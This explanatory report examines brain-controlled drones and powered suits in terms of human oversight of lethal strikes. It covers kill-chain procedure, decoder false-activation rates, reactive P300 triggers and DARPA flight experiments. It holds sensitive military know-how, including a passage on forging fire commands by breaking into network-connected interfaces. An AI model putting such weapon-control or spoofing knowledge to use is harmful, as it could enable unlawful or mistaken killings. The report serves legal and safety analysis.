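# Brain-controlled drones and powered suits: human oversight of lethal decisions

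## How a lethal decision is made, and what a brain interface would change

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands for a device. BCIs are still used mainly in medicine, where they let people with paralysis control a computer or a prosthetic limb. Armed forces are interested because a BCI could let a soldier direct a drone, or a powered suit (a worn frame with motors that add force to the wearer's movements), without using hands or voice. If the machine is armed, the soldier could also use the BCI to order it to fire. *Merging man and machine* (Koecke, 2025), a legal study of such weapons, lists the United States, China, Russia and France among the states that reportedly research BCIs.

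Most of this work is still in the laboratory or on paper, but it raises a legal difficulty because the law of armed conflict (international humanitarian law) places its duties on people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes this law, holds in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) that human commanders and combatants must judge whether each attack is lawful and must answer for that judgement. A brain interface might affect how they make it.

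### An ordinary remote strike

An engagement is the sequence from detecting a target to the weapon's effect on it. Thompson's *Cleared hot* describes one for the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone flown overseas by a crew in the United States. Thompson wrote for the US Air Force's public affairs office, so the account gives the procedure as the service intends it to run.

The crew has a pilot, an officer who is in command, and an enlisted sensor operator, who works the aircraft's sensors and targeting laser. Clausen's *Flying the RPA mission* also includes a mission intelligence coordinator in the same control station and other airmen who join from elsewhere. The crew can watch a place for a long time. In most of the wing's strikes, the target turns up during the mission rather than coming from a list that planners vetted beforehand.

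Once the crew has detected a possible target, the pilot tells a joint terminal attack controller, who directs air strikes for troops on the ground. People outside the cockpit then identify the target and decide whether to strike it. The controller works with the ground force commander, who consults a targeting specialist about the likely harm to civilians and a military lawyer about the legal requirements. If the commander confirms that the target is valid and accepts the estimate of harm, he asks the first one-star general in his chain of command for approval. The process from identification to strike takes between a few minutes and several hours.

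Once the attack is approved, the controller gives the crew a standard attack briefing, and the pilot tells the sensor operator exactly how the weapon will be delivered. The controller clears the attack, the crew runs through its checklists, and the pilot squeezes the trigger. That squeeze is the moment of command, when the instruction to attack goes to the weapon. A Hellfire missile flies towards the spot that the sensor operator marks with the laser, while a countdown runs to impact. The same crew then assesses the damage.

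People can stop an attack at two points. Before launch, the controller can call it off, and the crew holds fire until the legal and other requirements are met again. After launch, if a civilian walks into view, the controller can order the sensor operator to move the laser to a place where the missile will hurt nobody. Air Force crews call both of these aborts, but they require different things of people and machines, so it is better to name them separately. A veto stops an attack before the moment of command, and an abort stops or diverts it after that moment and before the effect.

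Other people hear or see nearly all of this. The pilot's report, the lawyer's advice, the general's approval and the briefing to the sensor operator are messages between people, and anyone who receives one can object. Even the trigger squeeze is a hand movement that others in the room can see. A colleague (any other person placed to object or intervene) would hardly have time to react to the squeeze itself, but would already know from the clearance and the checklist that it was coming.

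### Humans in, on and out of the loop

Writers on weapons policy describe a human as in, on or out of the loop. A human is in the loop when he or she gives each command to attack, as a Reaper pilot does. A human is on the loop when the weapon can attack by itself but the human supervises it and can stop it. Many close-in weapon systems, which shoot down incoming missiles, work this way. The ICRC notes that their users can cancel or suspend an attack. A human is out of the loop when he or she neither commands the attack nor supervises the weapon, as with a landmine that goes off when someone steps on it.

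The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) equates the US Defense Department's label "semi-autonomous" with in the loop and "human-supervised" with on the loop. These labels are a limited guide to whether anyone can stop an attack. The *Defense Primer* (2020) counted "fire and forget" munitions as in-the-loop weapons because a human selects the target, but the person who launches one may have no way to call it back. Human Rights Watch classes a weapon with a human on the loop as effectively out of the loop if the oversight is very limited.

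The ICRC (2026) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention after someone activates it. Its sensors compare the surroundings with a general target profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle, and a match triggers the strike. Some loitering munitions, which wait over an area for a target, work this way. A drone that only navigates by itself, or locks on to a target that a person chose, does not meet the definition. A drone that fires only on a brain signal from its operator also seems to fall outside it, but this depends on the signal being a human command, which is open to doubt with one kind of BCI.

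How common autonomous weapons are depends on the definition. The ICRC includes mines and close-in defences, so it says autonomous weapons are already in use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) uses the term for weapons whose sensors and algorithms identify a target independently, and describes these as "not yet in widespread development".

Meaningful human control is the disputed standard for how much human control over an attack is enough. The ICRC (2021) reported that experts broadly agreed that humans must keep control over the use of force, but were less clear about the type and degree of control. In Geneva in March 2026, states still held sharply divergent views, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Under the test Enemark proposes in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, somebody must have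 the opportunity to override the AI before an error does harm. An operator who has time to check whether software has tagged a target correctly would have control in this sense. Enemark cites the Patriot air defence system as a failure. In some past incidents it identified friendly aircraft as enemies, and its operators could have overridden it but did not, probably because they trusted it too much.

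Human-machine teaming means dividing a military task between people and partly autonomous machines. Enemark's example is the "Loyal Wingman", a drone that flies alongside a crewed fighter. Frank Kendall, as US Air Force secretary, envisaged up to five such drones for each jet. The pilot would give them standing instructions, such as to fly in a certain direction and search for a certain kind of object, rather than steer them or work their sensors continuously. The pilot would take over a drone's functions when necessary.

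### Active, reactive and passive interfaces

Every BCI uses software called a decoder, which infers a command for the machine from recorded brain signals. Some BCIs also send signals back into the brain. For a weapon, how the user produces the signal matters most. Koecke illustrates this with two versions of the same armed vehicle, a remote-controlled machine gun with a camera.

An active BCI is one that the user commands on purpose. Koecke's soldier looks around through the camera, finds a target, judges it lawful and imagines pressing a button with the right hand, instead of using a finger as the Reaper pilot does. The decoder recognises the pattern and the gun fires.

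A reactive BCI acts on the brain's response to something the user sees, without a deliberate command. Here the soldier looks for lawful targets in images of the vehicle's surroundings, which flash past at intervals of 200 to 500 milliseconds. About 250 to 500 milliseconds after a target appears, the soldier's brain produces a measurable response, which the system treats as the order to fire. Koecke says this happens before the soldier is aware of having seen the target, although the soldier can withdraw from the link at any time. Koecke uses both versions to illustrate a legal argument and draws them partly from feasibility studies; neither describes a weapon in service.

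A passive BCI monitors states such as stress or attention without giving commands. Enemark cites press reports that the Tempest, a fighter that Britain, Italy and Japan are developing, would monitor the pilot's brain signals through sensors in the helmet. According to these reports, software could take over if the pilot became overwhelmed or lost consciousness. Even an interface that issues no commands could therefore determine whether a person or a program controls an armed aircraft.

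All three kinds need sensors, which can be implanted or worn. Surgeons can place electrodes on the surface of the brain or push them into the tissue, which gives the most precise recordings but carries the risks of an operation. A less invasive method uses a stent or catheter to bring electrodes close to the brain through a blood vessel. Worn sensors need no surgery. Most use electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical activity through the scalp, but the skull weakens the signal. Companies already sell EEG headbands for concentration and meditation. A healthy soldier would presumably prefer a headset, but a weapon needs precise control, which favours an implant. How well decoders perform with either type of sensor has to be tested by experiment.

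### Why armed forces are interested

*Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (Mantellassi and Madziwa, 2025), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), is the fullest public survey of military uses of neurotechnology. It traces military interest in the field to the growing number of drones, sensors and connected devices on the battlefield, all producing data that somebody must analyse and act on. Soldiers have less time to decide and a heavier mental load. Commanders respond by relying more on AI, which works faster than people and leaves them further behind. Some military thinkers have concluded that the human is now the least efficient part of the system. A direct link to the brain is one proposal for keeping that human involved.

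Their survey ranges from treating injured soldiers to lie detection. The uses below are the ones that bear most directly on an attack.

| Proposed use | What the technology would do | Where it enters an engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Operating uncrewed vehicles | Carry commands from the brain to one or more drones, without keyboard or joystick | Command |
| Joining soldiers to battlefield networks | Bring data from drones, ground sensors and satellites directly to the soldier | Detection and identification |
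| Analysing surveillance | Help operators go through surveillance data faster | Detection and identification |
| Detecting mental strain | Show when a soldier's focus wanes, so that others can order rest or reassign the task | Choice of who decides |
| Controlling personnel in real time | Let commanders send orders to a soldier's brain or influence behaviour | Decision |

Mantellassi and Madziwa consider the first of these among the most probable military uses of BCIs and a key reason for developing military neurotechnology. They describe the last as one of the more speculative uses.

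Much of the current interest in brain interfaces concerns the soldier's condition rather than the control of weapons. In January 2026, Sternstein reported in *AI-powered military neurotech* that scientists worry AI may learn to monitor a soldier's mental state faster than anyone can protect the resulting data. At a Chinese aerospace medicine meeting in November, experts discussed using BCIs and mild electrical brain stimulation to keep aircrew resilient under stress (Global Times, *New BCI and neuromodulation technologies help military pilots combat mental fatigue*, 2026).

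A UNIDIR survey describes military neurotechnology as "still in its very early stages". It lags behind civilian work, and much of the research takes place in laboratories in a few countries. The components have limits, signals degrade inside living tissue, and scientists still don't fully understand the brain. The survey also reports an expectation that BCIs will let people operate swarms of drones "in the near future", which is hard to reconcile with that assessment. Other forecasts vary widely. Koecke cites a projection that BCIs will dominate military systems by the early 2030s, whereas a 2019 US Army report expected neural implants for controlling weapons by 2050 or sooner. Enemark calls the official predictions long-range and speculative, and the spread of roughly twenty years gives little reason to disagree.

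### What would change in the strike

A BCI in the Reaper's control station would hardly speed up an engagement, because approval takes minutes or hours while squeezing the trigger takes a fraction of a second. The gain would have to come where one person directs several machines or where an air battle leaves no time for a general's approval. In those settings, people also exchange the fewest messages and so have the fewest chances to object.

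Even in the slow case, a brain interface would change how the pilot gives the command. The pilot's hand would no longer move, so a colleague in the room would see nothing unless the system displayed the command. A decoder would turn the pilot's brain activity into the command, and it could misread the pilot's intention. The ICRC's *Warfare at the speed of thought* (2025) warns that this could make it hard to hold anyone accountable for a wrongful killing, because investigators might be unable to tell whether the user intended it, the device malfunctioned or the decoding software was at fault. Other parts of the strike could stay the same. The sensor operator could still move the laser away from a civilian, because that safeguard depends on the missile's guidance and a second person rather than on how the pilot gives the order.

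Human control of a brain-controlled weapon therefore depends on whether the person whose brain supplies the signal still decides to attack, and whether that person or a colleague can stop the attack before it is complete.

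## Reading a command to fire from brain signals

A brain-controlled weapon would act on an estimate of what its operator wants. The decoder receives voltages from electrodes, calculates how likely it is that the operator is giving a command, and sends the command if the likelihood is high enough. It can miss a command the operator meant to give, or send one the operator did not intend, which is called a false activation. Researchers have measured both errors, mostly in people with paralysis who use a BCI to type, move a cursor or play a game. None of these people was firing a weapon, so the results are only a rough guide to how a brain-controlled trigger would perform.

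### An implanted "click"

The brain click, a single command that the user gives by attempting a particular movement, is the closest thing to a trigger in this research. Candrea, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *A click-based electrocorticographic brain-computer interface*, tested one with a 61-year-old man who had ALS, a disease that progressively paralyses the body. Surgeons had laid 128 electrodes on the surface of his brain, over the areas for the arm and face. He clicked by briefly trying to close his right hand. He could still move his fingers slightly, so the researchers used a camera to record when each attempt began and timed the decoder against that recording.

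The system sampled each electrode 1,000 times a second. Every 100 milliseconds, software took the latest 256 milliseconds of signal and calculated its strength between 110 and 170 cycles a second, a band in which activity rises quickly when someone attempts a grasp. This reduced the raw voltages to 128 numbers, one for each electrode, which engineers call features. A classifier (a small neural network) used the last second of features to label the moment "rest" or "grasp".

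The software counted the "grasp" labels among the last seven and produced a click only when the count reached a threshold the researchers had set; a single "grasp" label was not enough. It then sent the click to the typing program and accepted no further clicks for one second, so that one attempt could not count twice.

The classifier had learned from 480 attempts to distinguish rest from grasp. The attempts were recorded in less than 44 minutes over four days. The man then used the classifier over a 90-day period without retraining, mainly to spell sentences by clicking when the right row, and then the right letter, lit up.

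### Imagined movement through the scalp

Reading commands from an EEG cap requires the same steps, but they are slower because the signal is weaker. *Improving motor imagery decoding methods for an EEG-based mobile brain-computer interface* (Tscherniak, Thiemann and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built for the 2024 Cybathlon, a competition for people with disabilities who use assistive technology. The user wore a 24-channel cap and either imagined one of two movements or rested. Imagining a movement weakens certain rhythms over the part of the brain that controls it, so the system used the strength of the signal between 8 and 30 cycles a second and its pattern across the scalp. A neural network gave each of the three states a probability. The system then averaged several of these results and sent the command for the most probable state.

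The decoder needed a full second of signal, the filter that cleaned the signal added 500 milliseconds, and the computing took only 117 milliseconds, for a total delay of about 1.6 seconds. In play, one command required several classifications, which added another 1.5 to 3 seconds. Tscherniak and colleagues cite a recommended limit of 250 milliseconds for systems in which the user continuously corrects the machine's movement.

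EEG can also pick up a movement before it starts. *Novel Time-Series Forecasting Method to Enhance Accuracy of Real-Time EEG Detection* describes a simulated real-time test with four people, in which the software detected 85% of ankle movements, on average 182 milliseconds before the foot moved. The long delay in the Cybathlon system therefore comes from its design as well as from recording through the scalp, and engineers could shorten it. They would still have to show that the faster decoder did not respond when the user did not intend to move.

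### Information transfer rate

Researchers often compare BCIs by their information transfer rate, which combines speed and accuracy in one number. The standard formula gives the information in each selection, in bits:

B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P) / (N − 1)]

N is the number of options and P is the probability that the decoder picks the right one. If each selection takes T seconds, the rate is 60B/T bits a minute. A decoder that does no better than chance has a rate of zero.

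The Cybathlon system had three options and was right 73% of the time in a training game. Each selection therefore carried about 0.47 bits, which at a delay of 1.617 seconds gives 17.6 bits a minute. Tscherniak and colleagues call this rate theoretical because it ignores the repeated classifications. Including them lowered it to between 6 and 9 bits a minute.

Implants are much faster. The user in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) moved a cursor and clicked at 2.9 bits a second, or 174 bits a minute. The task was different, so the comparison is rough. Some EEG systems are fast too. A review, *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in Visual Evoked Potential-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, gives rates of up to 325 bits a minute for interfaces that display several targets, each flickering at its own frequency. The user has to look at the right target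 to select it.

A high rate would not show that a BCI is safe to use as a trigger. The formula assumes that all options are equally likely, but an armed soldier spends nearly all the time not firing. It also counts all errors equally, so a decoder that misses one command in twenty can get the same score as one that fires by mistake one time in twenty.

### Missed commands and false activations

Every decoder has a threshold, and lowering it reduces missed commands but increases false ones. Candrea and colleagues first required all seven votes for a click. After several weeks they lowered the requirement to four, because the user preferred a more responsive system even if it made more false clicks. The detector then caught more of his attempts and reacted a quarter of a second sooner, but the median rate of false clicks rose from 1.74 to 6.03 an hour. Unlike the gain in speed, the differences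 in detection and false clicks were not statistically clear, because they rest on a handful of sessions with one person.

Newer work reports shorter delays. *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (Zou, Gamez and colleagues, 2025) describes tests with a paralysed man who had electrodes inside his brain tissue. He clicked by trying to move a finger. In the first test he clicked when a target appeared on a black screen, and in the second he clicked to brake a simulated car when an obstacle appeared.

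| Decoder and setting | Commands detected | Typical delay | False activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candrea and colleagues, 7 of 7 votes | 94.9% | 0.93 s | 0.029 a minute |
| Candrea and colleagues, 4 of 7 votes | 97.8% | 0.68 s | 0.101 a minute |
| Candrea and colleagues, retrained decoder, 6 of 7 votes | 94.8% | 0.86 s | 0.20 a minute |
| Zou and colleagues, target on a screen | 98.4% | 0.14 s | specificity 73.3% |
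| Zou and colleagues, simulated braking | over 90% | 0.29 s | specificity over 90% |

Candrea and colleagues timed the click from the start of the attempted grasp, whereas Zou and colleagues timed it from the appearance of the target, so their figure also includes the time the man took to see it. He reacted faster on average than 20 able-bodied people using a computer mouse, presumably in part because his signal did not have to travel to a hand. But he was less accurate than they were in the simpler task, where his specificity (correctly withheld clicks as a share of those plus all false clicks) was only 73.3%. The false clicks include some that came too early or too late after a real target, so this figure does not mean that the decoder clicked in a quarter of the trials without a target.

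Older click decoders were slower. According to Candrea and colleagues, an implant in a blood vessel chose among five targets with 97.4% accuracy when it took 2.5 seconds, but with only about 82% when it took 0.9 seconds. Accuracy also varies from person to person. *Motor activity in gamma and high gamma bands recorded with a Stentrode* reports that the same type of implant distinguished attempted movements with 91% accuracy for one person with ALS and 70% for another.

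### Thirty-six false commands an hour

Even a very accurate decoder can send many false commands, because it checks the operator's brain signals so often. If it checks for a command ten times a second, it makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it wrongly detects a command in one of every 1,000 checks while the operator is idle, it sends about 36 false commands in an hour when the operator is idle throughout. This assumes that the error rate stays constant and that each false detection is enough to send a command.

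Voting removes the last assumption, but it prevents fewer false clicks than it would if errors were independent. The classifier was wrong roughly one time in ten when Candrea and colleagues checked it on recorded data. Even if idle decisions were wrong that often, a rule that requires seven "grasp" labels in a row would produce a false click only about once in 280 hours if errors were independent. Their decoder made more than one an hour under this rule. Errors must therefore come in runs, probably because successive decisions share much of the same signal and because brain activity that resembles a grasp lasts longer than a tenth of a second.

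The median also doesn't reflect some bad sessions. For the seven-vote setting, the median was 0.029 false clicks a minute, below the entire 95% confidence interval for the mean, which runs from 0.04 to 0.24.

These results are excellent for typing. The man made more than ten correct clicks a minute, and a false click might enter a wrong letter or word, which he then had to delete. But a soldier might intend to fire only once in an eight-hour shift. If the median false-click rate of 1.74 an hour also held while the user was idle, the decoder would send about 14 false commands during that shift.

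One remedy is to accept commands only during set periods, an option that *Comparison of Classifier Calibration Schemes for Movement Intention Detection* raises for rehabilitation. On a weapon, a person could open the period with an ordinary switch after the attack was approved. At 36 false commands an hour, a ten-second period would still carry a roughly one in ten risk of a false command. At 1.74 an hour, the risk would be about one in 200. Colleagues could also see the switch being used, but using it would take away some of the speed that armed forces want from the interface.

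The right threshold depends on what the command does. The same study suggests that in rehabilitation it is probably more important to catch every attempt, even if that means more false detections. For a command to fire, avoiding false detections matters more than catching every attempt. A command to stop an attack is more like rehabilitation, since a missed "stop" could kill someone and a false one usually wastes a shot. An operator who had to fire and abort through the same decoder would therefore need a separate threshold for each, and probably a separate mental command as well.

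### Errors that a quiet laboratory does not reveal

The error rate of a decoder also depends on what else the brain is doing. Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025), in *Don't put words in my mouth*, tested decoders for spoken syllables in five people who had temporary electrodes on the brain for epilepsy treatment. They trained each decoder on moments when the person spoke or rested. The decoders mistook rest for speech in only 0.7% of cases. The researchers then tested them on brain recordings made while the same people silently watched a video of a woman saying the syllables. On average, the decoders classified 36.6% of her syllables as spoken by the participant, with a range of 4% to 93% between people.

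Part of the problem was that signals differed between recordings, some of them made on different days. Correcting for this lowered the average to 21.1%, but one participant's figure rose. A classifier that was also trained on examples of listening could tell speaking, listening and rest apart with about 92% accuracy, so designers can reduce this kind of error once they know about it.

The study used single syllables and people who could speak, and it does not give an error rate for any military system. It is still relevant to a soldier who gives spoken or silently mouthed commands through a BCI while listening to a radio. More generally, designers have to anticipate each such confusion and collect examples of it, and combat causes many more of them than a hospital room does.

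### The response to a target in a stream of pictures

A reactive BCI reads the brain's response to a target in a rapid sequence of images. This response, a wave called the P300, peaks about 300 to 500 milliseconds after a rare target appears, according to *Multirapid Serial Visual Presentation Framework for EEG-Based Target Detection*. Electrodes on the scalp record the wave, which is strongest towards the back of the head.

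The software records the exact time at which each image appears and cuts out the stretch of EEG that follows. A classifier trained on earlier examples uses the voltages at each electrode to score how closely that stretch resembles the response to a target. If the score crosses the threshold, the system marks the image. An armed version would send the order to fire at whatever the image showed. At ten images a second, three to five more images appear before the response peaks, so a small timing error would attach the command to the wrong image.

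The P300 is a poor substitute for a decision to attack. *The Changing Face of P300 BCIs* describes it as largest for events that the viewer considers important. Its timing reflects how quickly the brain evaluates what it sees, independently of preparing a movement. A friendly vehicle or a civilian running into view might also be important to the viewer and produce a similar wave. When people use the P300 to spell, the screen can flash the same letter repeatedly while the user counts the flashes, but a moving target may appear in only one picture, so there may be only one response to measure.

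Rare targets also cause a statistical problem, because false alarms can outnumber correct detections. Suppose one image in 1,000 shows a real target, and the system detects 90% of targets but also responds to 5% of the other images. Among 100,000 images, it detects 90 of the 100 targets and responds to 4,995 of the 99,900 images without a target. About 98% of its 5,085 "fire" signals are therefore wrong.

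In general, if d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the share of images with a target, the share of signals that are correct is

db / [db + f(1 − b)]

The example assumes that both error rates stay the same no matter how rare targets are, that each image counts once, and that nothing else checks the signal before the weapon fires. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09% for even half of the signals to be correct.

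Software could also improve the odds by discarding most of the empty images first. If one in ten of the remaining images showed a target, two thirds of the signals would be correct. This approach has a limit, because the P300 is a response to infrequent events and would presumably weaken if targets became common.

### DARPA's threat-detection programme

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried this combination of software and brain signals in its Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System (CT2WS), which it launched in 2008 to help soldiers who scan the landscape for threats. Existing equipment, such as binoculars, cameras and portable radars, missed at least 47% of threats. The agency described the program's results in *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (2012).

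The kit consisted of a 120-megapixel video camera on a tripod, software that picked out possible targets, and an EEG cap. The user saw about ten of the selected images a second, and the system registered which ones produced a P300. DARPA tested it in desert in Arizona, tropical terrain in Hawaii and open country in California.

The camera and software alone produced 810 false alarms an hour, because they also reacted to things like birds and swaying branches. Including the person cut this to five an hour, and the system recognised 91% of targets. Adding a commercial radar raised detection to 100%.

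These figures are impressive, but events were much more frequent in the test than real threats would be for most sentries. DARPA gives 2,304 "target events" an hour, or one every 1.6 seconds. If these were all real targets, the system made about 2,100 correct detections for every five false ones. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same, a sentry who faced one real threat an hour would get five false alarms for each correct one. That would be very useful in a warning system like CT2WS, because the user could look at the image again before anyone acted on it. If the same signal fired a gun, most of the shots would be mistakes.

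### Is the brain faster than a computer?

The case for a reactive trigger depends partly on speed. Koecke writes that the brain reacts to a target "much faster than any computer could", but this is not true of machine vision in 2025 and 2026. By Koecke's own figures, the brain takes 250 to 500 milliseconds to respond. Object-detection software that was already common well before 2025 processes ordinary video at 30 frames a second, or about 33 milliseconds a frame. A reactive BCI also needs a computer to decode the brain's response, which adds to the delay. Even in CT2WS, software scanned the scene first and showed the person only what it had selected.

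CT2WS showed that a person could remove over 99% of the false alarms that the software of the time produced. Better software would leave fewer to remove, and only a test of the software and the person on the same military imagery could show how much a human viewer still adds. People may still be better at recognising something unusual or ambiguous, such as a civilian carrying a tool that resembles a weapon. But that takes a second look and some thought, and a system that fires on the viewer's first response to a picture leaves no time for either. A reactive BCI therefore makes more sense as a way to choose images for closer inspection than as a trigger.

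### Stress, fatigue and drift

Decoders usually perform worse outside the conditions in which they were trained. The Cybathlon system classified 84% of its user's recorded signals correctly, but in the competition he completed only one of ten tasks in eight minutes. Tscherniak and colleagues attribute this mainly to stress and the challenging surroundings, and also to the system's delays. After more practice and with more training data, he completed three. This is one person's result, and stress was not the only difference, but battle is much more stressful than a competition.

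Fatigue is harder to judge. *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces for Real‐Time Motor Decoding*, a 12-day trial of an implant on the brain's surface, found that performance on the harder task was closely related to the participant's state, but did not separate tiredness from other causes. The click user rated his mental effort at under 10 out of 100, but he was spelling in a laboratory with no danger to watch for. We can't infer much from either result about a soldier who has gone a night without sleep.

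Signals also change over time, which engineers call drift. It affects EEG users most. The Cybathlon team had to retrain its classifier before every session, which took about half an hour. In *Design and Demonstration of a Hybrid FES-BCI-Based Robotic Neurorehabilitation System*, an EEG trigger detected 62.6% of attempted movements on average, and the researchers had to adjust its threshold during the session for six of ten users. Implants can be much steadier. *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, by the team behind the 2026 cursor study, reports that their participant, Casey, used his implant at home for nearly two years with stable accuracy and no extensive daily recalibration.

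A detector that has worked steadily for months can still fail suddenly. On day 118 after the end of training, the click detector in the study by Candrea and colleagues began to miss many more attempts. The brain's response to an attempted grasp had weakened at some electrodes. The researchers found no fault in the equipment or software, and the man's strength, neurological examination and brain scans showed no change. A new detector, trained on 15 minutes of data collected about four months later, restored performance.

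Regular retraining might prevent such failures, but it could also cause more false clicks. In a simulation, a detector that kept learning from recent sessions caught 99.1% of attempts instead of 97.3%, but false clicks rose from about 9 to 38 an hour. The researchers suspect that the updated versions had learned from misleading examples. A military user would therefore have to retest a decoder after each update for both false activations and missed commands.

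### Spoofed signals

An adversary could also deliberately cause a false activation. Mantellassi and Madziwa report that researchers have shown network-connected BCIs to be vulnerable to cyberattack. An attacker might steal recordings of a soldier's brain activity, disable the device, or feed it false signals or altered data that cause unintended movements. On the battlefield, a force could lose an uncrewed vehicle or have the enemy take it over. Mantellassi and Madziwa avoid the term "brain hacking" because the attacker breaks into a connected device, not the brain.

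The safeguards against ordinary decoding errors would do little against this threat. Votes and thresholds filter signals from the electrodes, so they cannot catch a command that someone inserts between the decoder and the weapon. The operator might not notice the forged command either, because they would have felt no intention to fire and made no movement. A safeguard against such a command would have to be outside the brain link, such as a separate confirmation that the weapon requires before firing.

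## Flying drones by brain signals

Steering a drone by brain signals, called piloting, is harder than sending a single click because the user has to keep correcting the drone's course. In goal selection, the user instead picks a destination or task, and software works out the movements. Researchers have tried both methods with real machines and in simulators, and the two give the user very different amounts of control.

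### Quadcopters and scalp caps

Doud, Lucas and colleagues at the University of Minnesota began with a simulation. In *Continuous Three-Dimensional Control of a Virtual Helicopter* (2011), they trained three people to fly a virtual helicopter by imagining movements. Software converted the participants' EEG rhythms into forces on the helicopter at every step of the simulation.

Two years later the group flew a real quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors. In *Quadcopter control in three-dimensional space*, Lafleur, Cassady and colleagues (2013) trained five people to fly it while watching through a camera on its front. According to ISPR's *With EEG skullcap, a mind-controlled quadcopter flies using imaginary fists*, they were three women and two men in their twenties. Each wore a cap with 64 electrodes, and a computer decoded their brain signals and sent commands to the drone by WiFi.

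The users steered in one dimension by imagining moving the left or right hand, and in another by imagining moving both hands or resting. Individual users reached up to 90.5% of the valid targets, but the drone averaged only 0.69 metres a second in a straight line, about half walking pace. According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, continuous flight is harder than most laboratory tasks because the user has to keep giving commands without the separate, cued trials of a typical cursor experiment.

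Several later demonstrations gave the pilot a simpler task. In 2015 the Portuguese company Tekever showed journalists a man in an EEG cap moving a dot up or down a laptop screen. Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers reported that an uncrewed aircraft overhead turned right when the dot went up and left when it went down. In April 2016, at the University of Florida, 16 people raced drones along a ten-yard indoor course. The Daily Beast quotes the event's lead developer as saying that the software learned to recognise two states, relaxing and imagining pushing an object.

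Duan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Quadcopter Flight Control Using a Non-invasive Multi-Modal Brain Computer Interface*, combined different signals to give users more commands. Users imagined movements to fly the drone forward to the left or right, looked at flickering targets to make it rise or descend, and blinked to switch between these two modes while it hovered. EEG picks up blinks, but they are muscle movements, so a flight that looks entirely brain-controlled can depend partly on muscles.

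### DARPA's simulated aircraft

DARPA worked with brain implants instead. In 2015 its director, Arati Prabhakar, revealed that Jan Scheuermann, a 55-year-old woman with paralysis, had flown an F-35 fighter simulator. According to an article posted by the Schwartz Lab in Pittsburgh, Scheuermann had agreed in 2012 to have two implants on her brain so that she could control a robotic arm.

Kryger, Wester and colleagues (2017), in *Flight simulation using a Brain-Computer Interface*, appear to describe the same work. Over six sessions they varied the type of aircraft, the view and the control settings until their volunteer could fly. They judged by eye whether she could perform the manoeuvres they requested, stay on a flight path and avoid dives, spins and crashes. The paper shows that a decoder built for a robotic arm could also steer a simulated aircraft, but it gives no error rate to compare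 with other systems.

In September 2018 Justin Sanchez, who ran DARPA's biological technologies office, announced that brain signals could now command "not just one aircraft but three simultaneous types of aircraft". Defense One's *It's Now Possible To Telepathically Communicate with a Drone Swarm* (2018) opened by claiming that a person with a brain chip could pilot a swarm of drones or advanced fighter jets, but made clear that the aircraft were simulated.

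Tim Kilbride, a DARPA spokesperson, gave The Daily Beast a more exact account. The tests took place in Pittsburgh between June 2016 and January 2017 and used only simulated aircraft. Nathan Copeland, who is partially paralysed and has a brain implant, steered a lead aircraft vertically and sideways through hoops in the centre of a screen. At the same time, he corrected the sideways course of two uncrewed support aircraft, which had to pass through their own hoops at the top of the screen.

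Sanchez also said that the aircraft could send signals back to the user's brain, and implied that all three could do this. According to Kilbride, DARPA tested the feedback in a separate phase with a single drone. When the drone needed to correct its course, the user felt a sensation that prompted a left or right turn. Kilbride's account is more specific, so the announcement probably merged two experiments. Neither man gave a success rate or a delay.

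### Four finger movements and a virtual quadcopter

*A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* (Willsey, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of brain-controlled flight. The volunteer, T5, was a 69-year-old man whose spinal cord injury had left him with only small, non-functional movements of his arms and legs. In 2016, surgeons had placed two 96-electrode arrays in the part of his brain that controls the right hand. Flying a quadcopter was one of his main goals.

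T5 first watched a virtual hand and tried to move his own fingers in time with it, which gave the decoder examples to learn from. Then he controlled the virtual hand himself. The researchers assumed that any movement away from a target was a decoding error and updated the decoder to correct it. The decoder, a small neural network, used the latest 150 milliseconds of brain activity, in steps of 50 milliseconds, to estimate how fast he was trying to move his fingers. He could move the thumb in two dimensions, the index and middle fingers together, and the ring and little fingers together, for a total of four independent movements, or degrees of freedom.

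In the main finger test, two groups of fingers had to reach new targets while the third stayed still. T5 completed 98.7% of 524 trials, taking 1.98 seconds on average. In the last four blocks, after more practice, he completed every trial and the average fell to 1.58 seconds, or 76 targets a minute at two targets per trial.

T5's thumb moved the quadcopter forwards, backwards and sideways, his index and middle fingers controlled its height, and his ring and little fingers turned it. The further a finger moved from its neutral position, the faster the drone went. Software nudged fingers that were nearly neutral back to that position, so that the drone would stay still when he wanted it to.

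The drone was virtual and flew around a virtual basketball court with two large rings. In one day T5 finished the obstacle course 12 times, averaging 222 seconds each, and missed only two of 168 rings. The researchers did not penalise him for hitting a ring or straying from the course. In a second test, rings appeared one at a time in random places, and he flew through 28 in ten minutes, an average of one every 21 seconds. Each ring timed out after 20 seconds, so he must have missed some.

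Willsey and colleagues describe this as more than a sixfold improvement on the Minnesota quadcopter, whose users flew through 3.1 rings in four minutes. That is generous, because it compares T5's best run on a simulated course with results from a real drone. His rate with random rings was three to four times that of the Minnesota users, and close to the three rings a minute that able-bodied people achieved with a keyboard in the Minnesota test. The courses differed, but the gap between an implant and an ordinary controller seems to have narrowed a great deal.

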